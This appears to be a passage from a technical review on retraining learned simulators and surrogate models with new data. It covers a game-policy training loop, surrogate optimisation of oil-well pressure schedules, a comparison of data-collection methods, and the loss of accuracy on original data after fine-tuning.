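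To test the simulators, Kieto recorded 100 more games played by the final policy. None of these games were in the simulators' training data. Each simulator started from real states in these games and received the players' real actions. The table gives each simulator's errors after 200 time steps, in the game's own units, and the number of defensive towers it predicted would fall, divided by the number that fell.

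| Simulator | Error in hero position | Error in hero health | Error in tower health | Predicted / real tower falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 22.8 | 127.5 | 87.0 | 1.79 |
| After a first round of new games | 13.6 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 1.27 |
| After continuous retraining | 9.7 | 69.4 | 42.7 | 1.16 |
| Forecast of no change | 28.5 | 104.9 | 48.8 | – |

The first simulator had predicted about the right number of tower falls on its original training games. On the policy's games, it predicted 79% too many, and its health predictions were less accurate than assuming that health would not change.

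Dann and colleagues' guarantee helps explain why the policy's own games are useful. Its bound grows with κ, which is large when a policy often visits states that are rare in the data. In the earlier example, κ was at least 5,000. If a quarter of the data came from that policy, κ would be at most 40. This limit holds only for the policy that supplied the data, so the developer has to keep collecting games from it as it changes.

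Kieto measured the benefit by freezing two simulators, one from before the loop and one from after it, and training the same starting policy in each. The policy had won 53% of its real games. Its win rate ended at 49.0% in the old simulator and 58.2% in the new one. The difference was 9.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 14.7. That interval comes from 1,200 games but only four training runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The new simulator also had more training in total, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from using the policy's own games.

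The final policy won 70.2% of its games, but retraining the simulator was not enough to achieve this. In earlier runs of the loop, wins in 60 real games rose to about 30, then fell to between zero and eight within a few updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the simulator tracked this collapse. Training became stable after he removed a penalty for dying and added one for departing from the policy that had done best in real games so far.

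The retrained simulator still produced only 17% as many stuns (attacks that briefly disable a hero) as the real game, and 42% as many hero deaths. The policy rarely used a stun to set up a kill, and its heroes died 3.3 times for each kill they made. This kind of loop collects data from the current policy's play, so it may include few examples of tactics a better policy would need.

This single-author study tested the policy against one opponent. The policy won only from one side of the map, and the opponent also wins every game from that side when it plays against itself.

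### Matching the samples to an optimiser

A developer who knows roughly where a search will go can choose suitable training data before it starts. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (Valiyev, Cornelio and Jafarpour, 2026) does this for an oil well. Lowering the pressure at the bottom of the well draws oil out faster, but it also squeezes the rock and closes the cracks the oil flows through. The task is to find the schedule of about 20 pressures that produces the most oil in total. The reference simulator simulates oil flow and rock deformation together, and one optimisation with it can take hours or days.

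Valiyev and colleagues could run the simulator only about 50 to 150 times to produce training data, so the choice of pressure schedules mattered a great deal. If each of the 19 changes in pressure were equally likely to be up or down, only one schedule in about 524,000 would fall throughout, yet falling schedules are typical of real wells. They first tried straight declines with random noise and values drawn from a moving range, then declines of varying steepness. They settled on a mixture of smooth declines and schedules that hold the pressure constant for a while, which looked more like the schedules their optimiser tried.

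They report that this structured sampling made the surrogate significantly more accurate than naive sampling did. The schedules found with the surrogate came within a few percent of the full simulator's solutions in total oil production, using up to a thousandth of the computation. The failures were mainly schedules near the edge of the training data and searches that stopped at a local optimum.

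This kind of sampling needs fewer reference runs than a continuous loop, but it depends on a good guess about where the optimum lies. In earlier work with the full simulator, the team found that the best schedules sometimes raise the pressure again. If the training data contained no such schedules, the surrogate would have to extrapolate to predict their production. Valiyev and colleagues checked the final schedule with the full simulator, which shows whether its predicted production is right but not whether the search missed a better schedule.

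### What the new data cost

The methods make different demands on the reference system, and they change event frequencies in different ways.

| Method | What the reference system has to do | Amount used in one example | Event frequencies in the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Label any state on request | About 100 DFT calculations | Distorted, usually with no known weights |
| Splitting | Restart from saved states | 400 runs of 37 days, plus 100 years to train the emulator | Distorted, but with known weights |
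| Generated storms | Nothing new | No new runs | Those of the record, plus the generator's bias |
| Games by the current policy | Run the policy | About 7,500 games for the continuous loop | Those of the current policy |
| Samples matched to an optimiser | Run the chosen schedules | 50 to 150 runs | Set by the developer |

Kieto's project used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between policies. Running that many trials is practical for a computer game but not for most physical robots. Active learning and splitting are even harder to apply to a real system, because nobody can set the atmosphere or a falling robot to a chosen state. Developers have to use a trusted simulator instead, so the new data contain that simulator's errors.

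Training on new data can also make a model less accurate on its original data. The review describes how Hwang and colleagues adapted a general-purpose potential to gold surfaces. Fine-tuning on 40 new arrangements cut the energy error on those surfaces from 14.8 to 4.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, but raised the error on the original bulk materials from 11 to 302. Training on the original data as well held this second error to 27, but took about 100 times as long and gave a somewhat larger error on gold. Hwang and colleagues did not use active learning to choose their arrangements, so the damage came from training on a narrow set, not from active learning itself. Kieto's loop had some protection against this because it drew three quarters of each batch from other games.

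Distorted frequencies matter most when a developer uses the new data for testing. If they hold back a tenth of the actively selected states as a test set, the average error on those states does not estimate the average error in use. Importance weights cannot fix this if the program selects only states above a disagreement threshold, because states below it had no chance of being selected. The developer needs a separate test set drawn without regard to disagreement. With splitting, the developer can use the recorded weights to estimate, from the same catalogue, both the error on extreme events and how often those events occur in the reference system.
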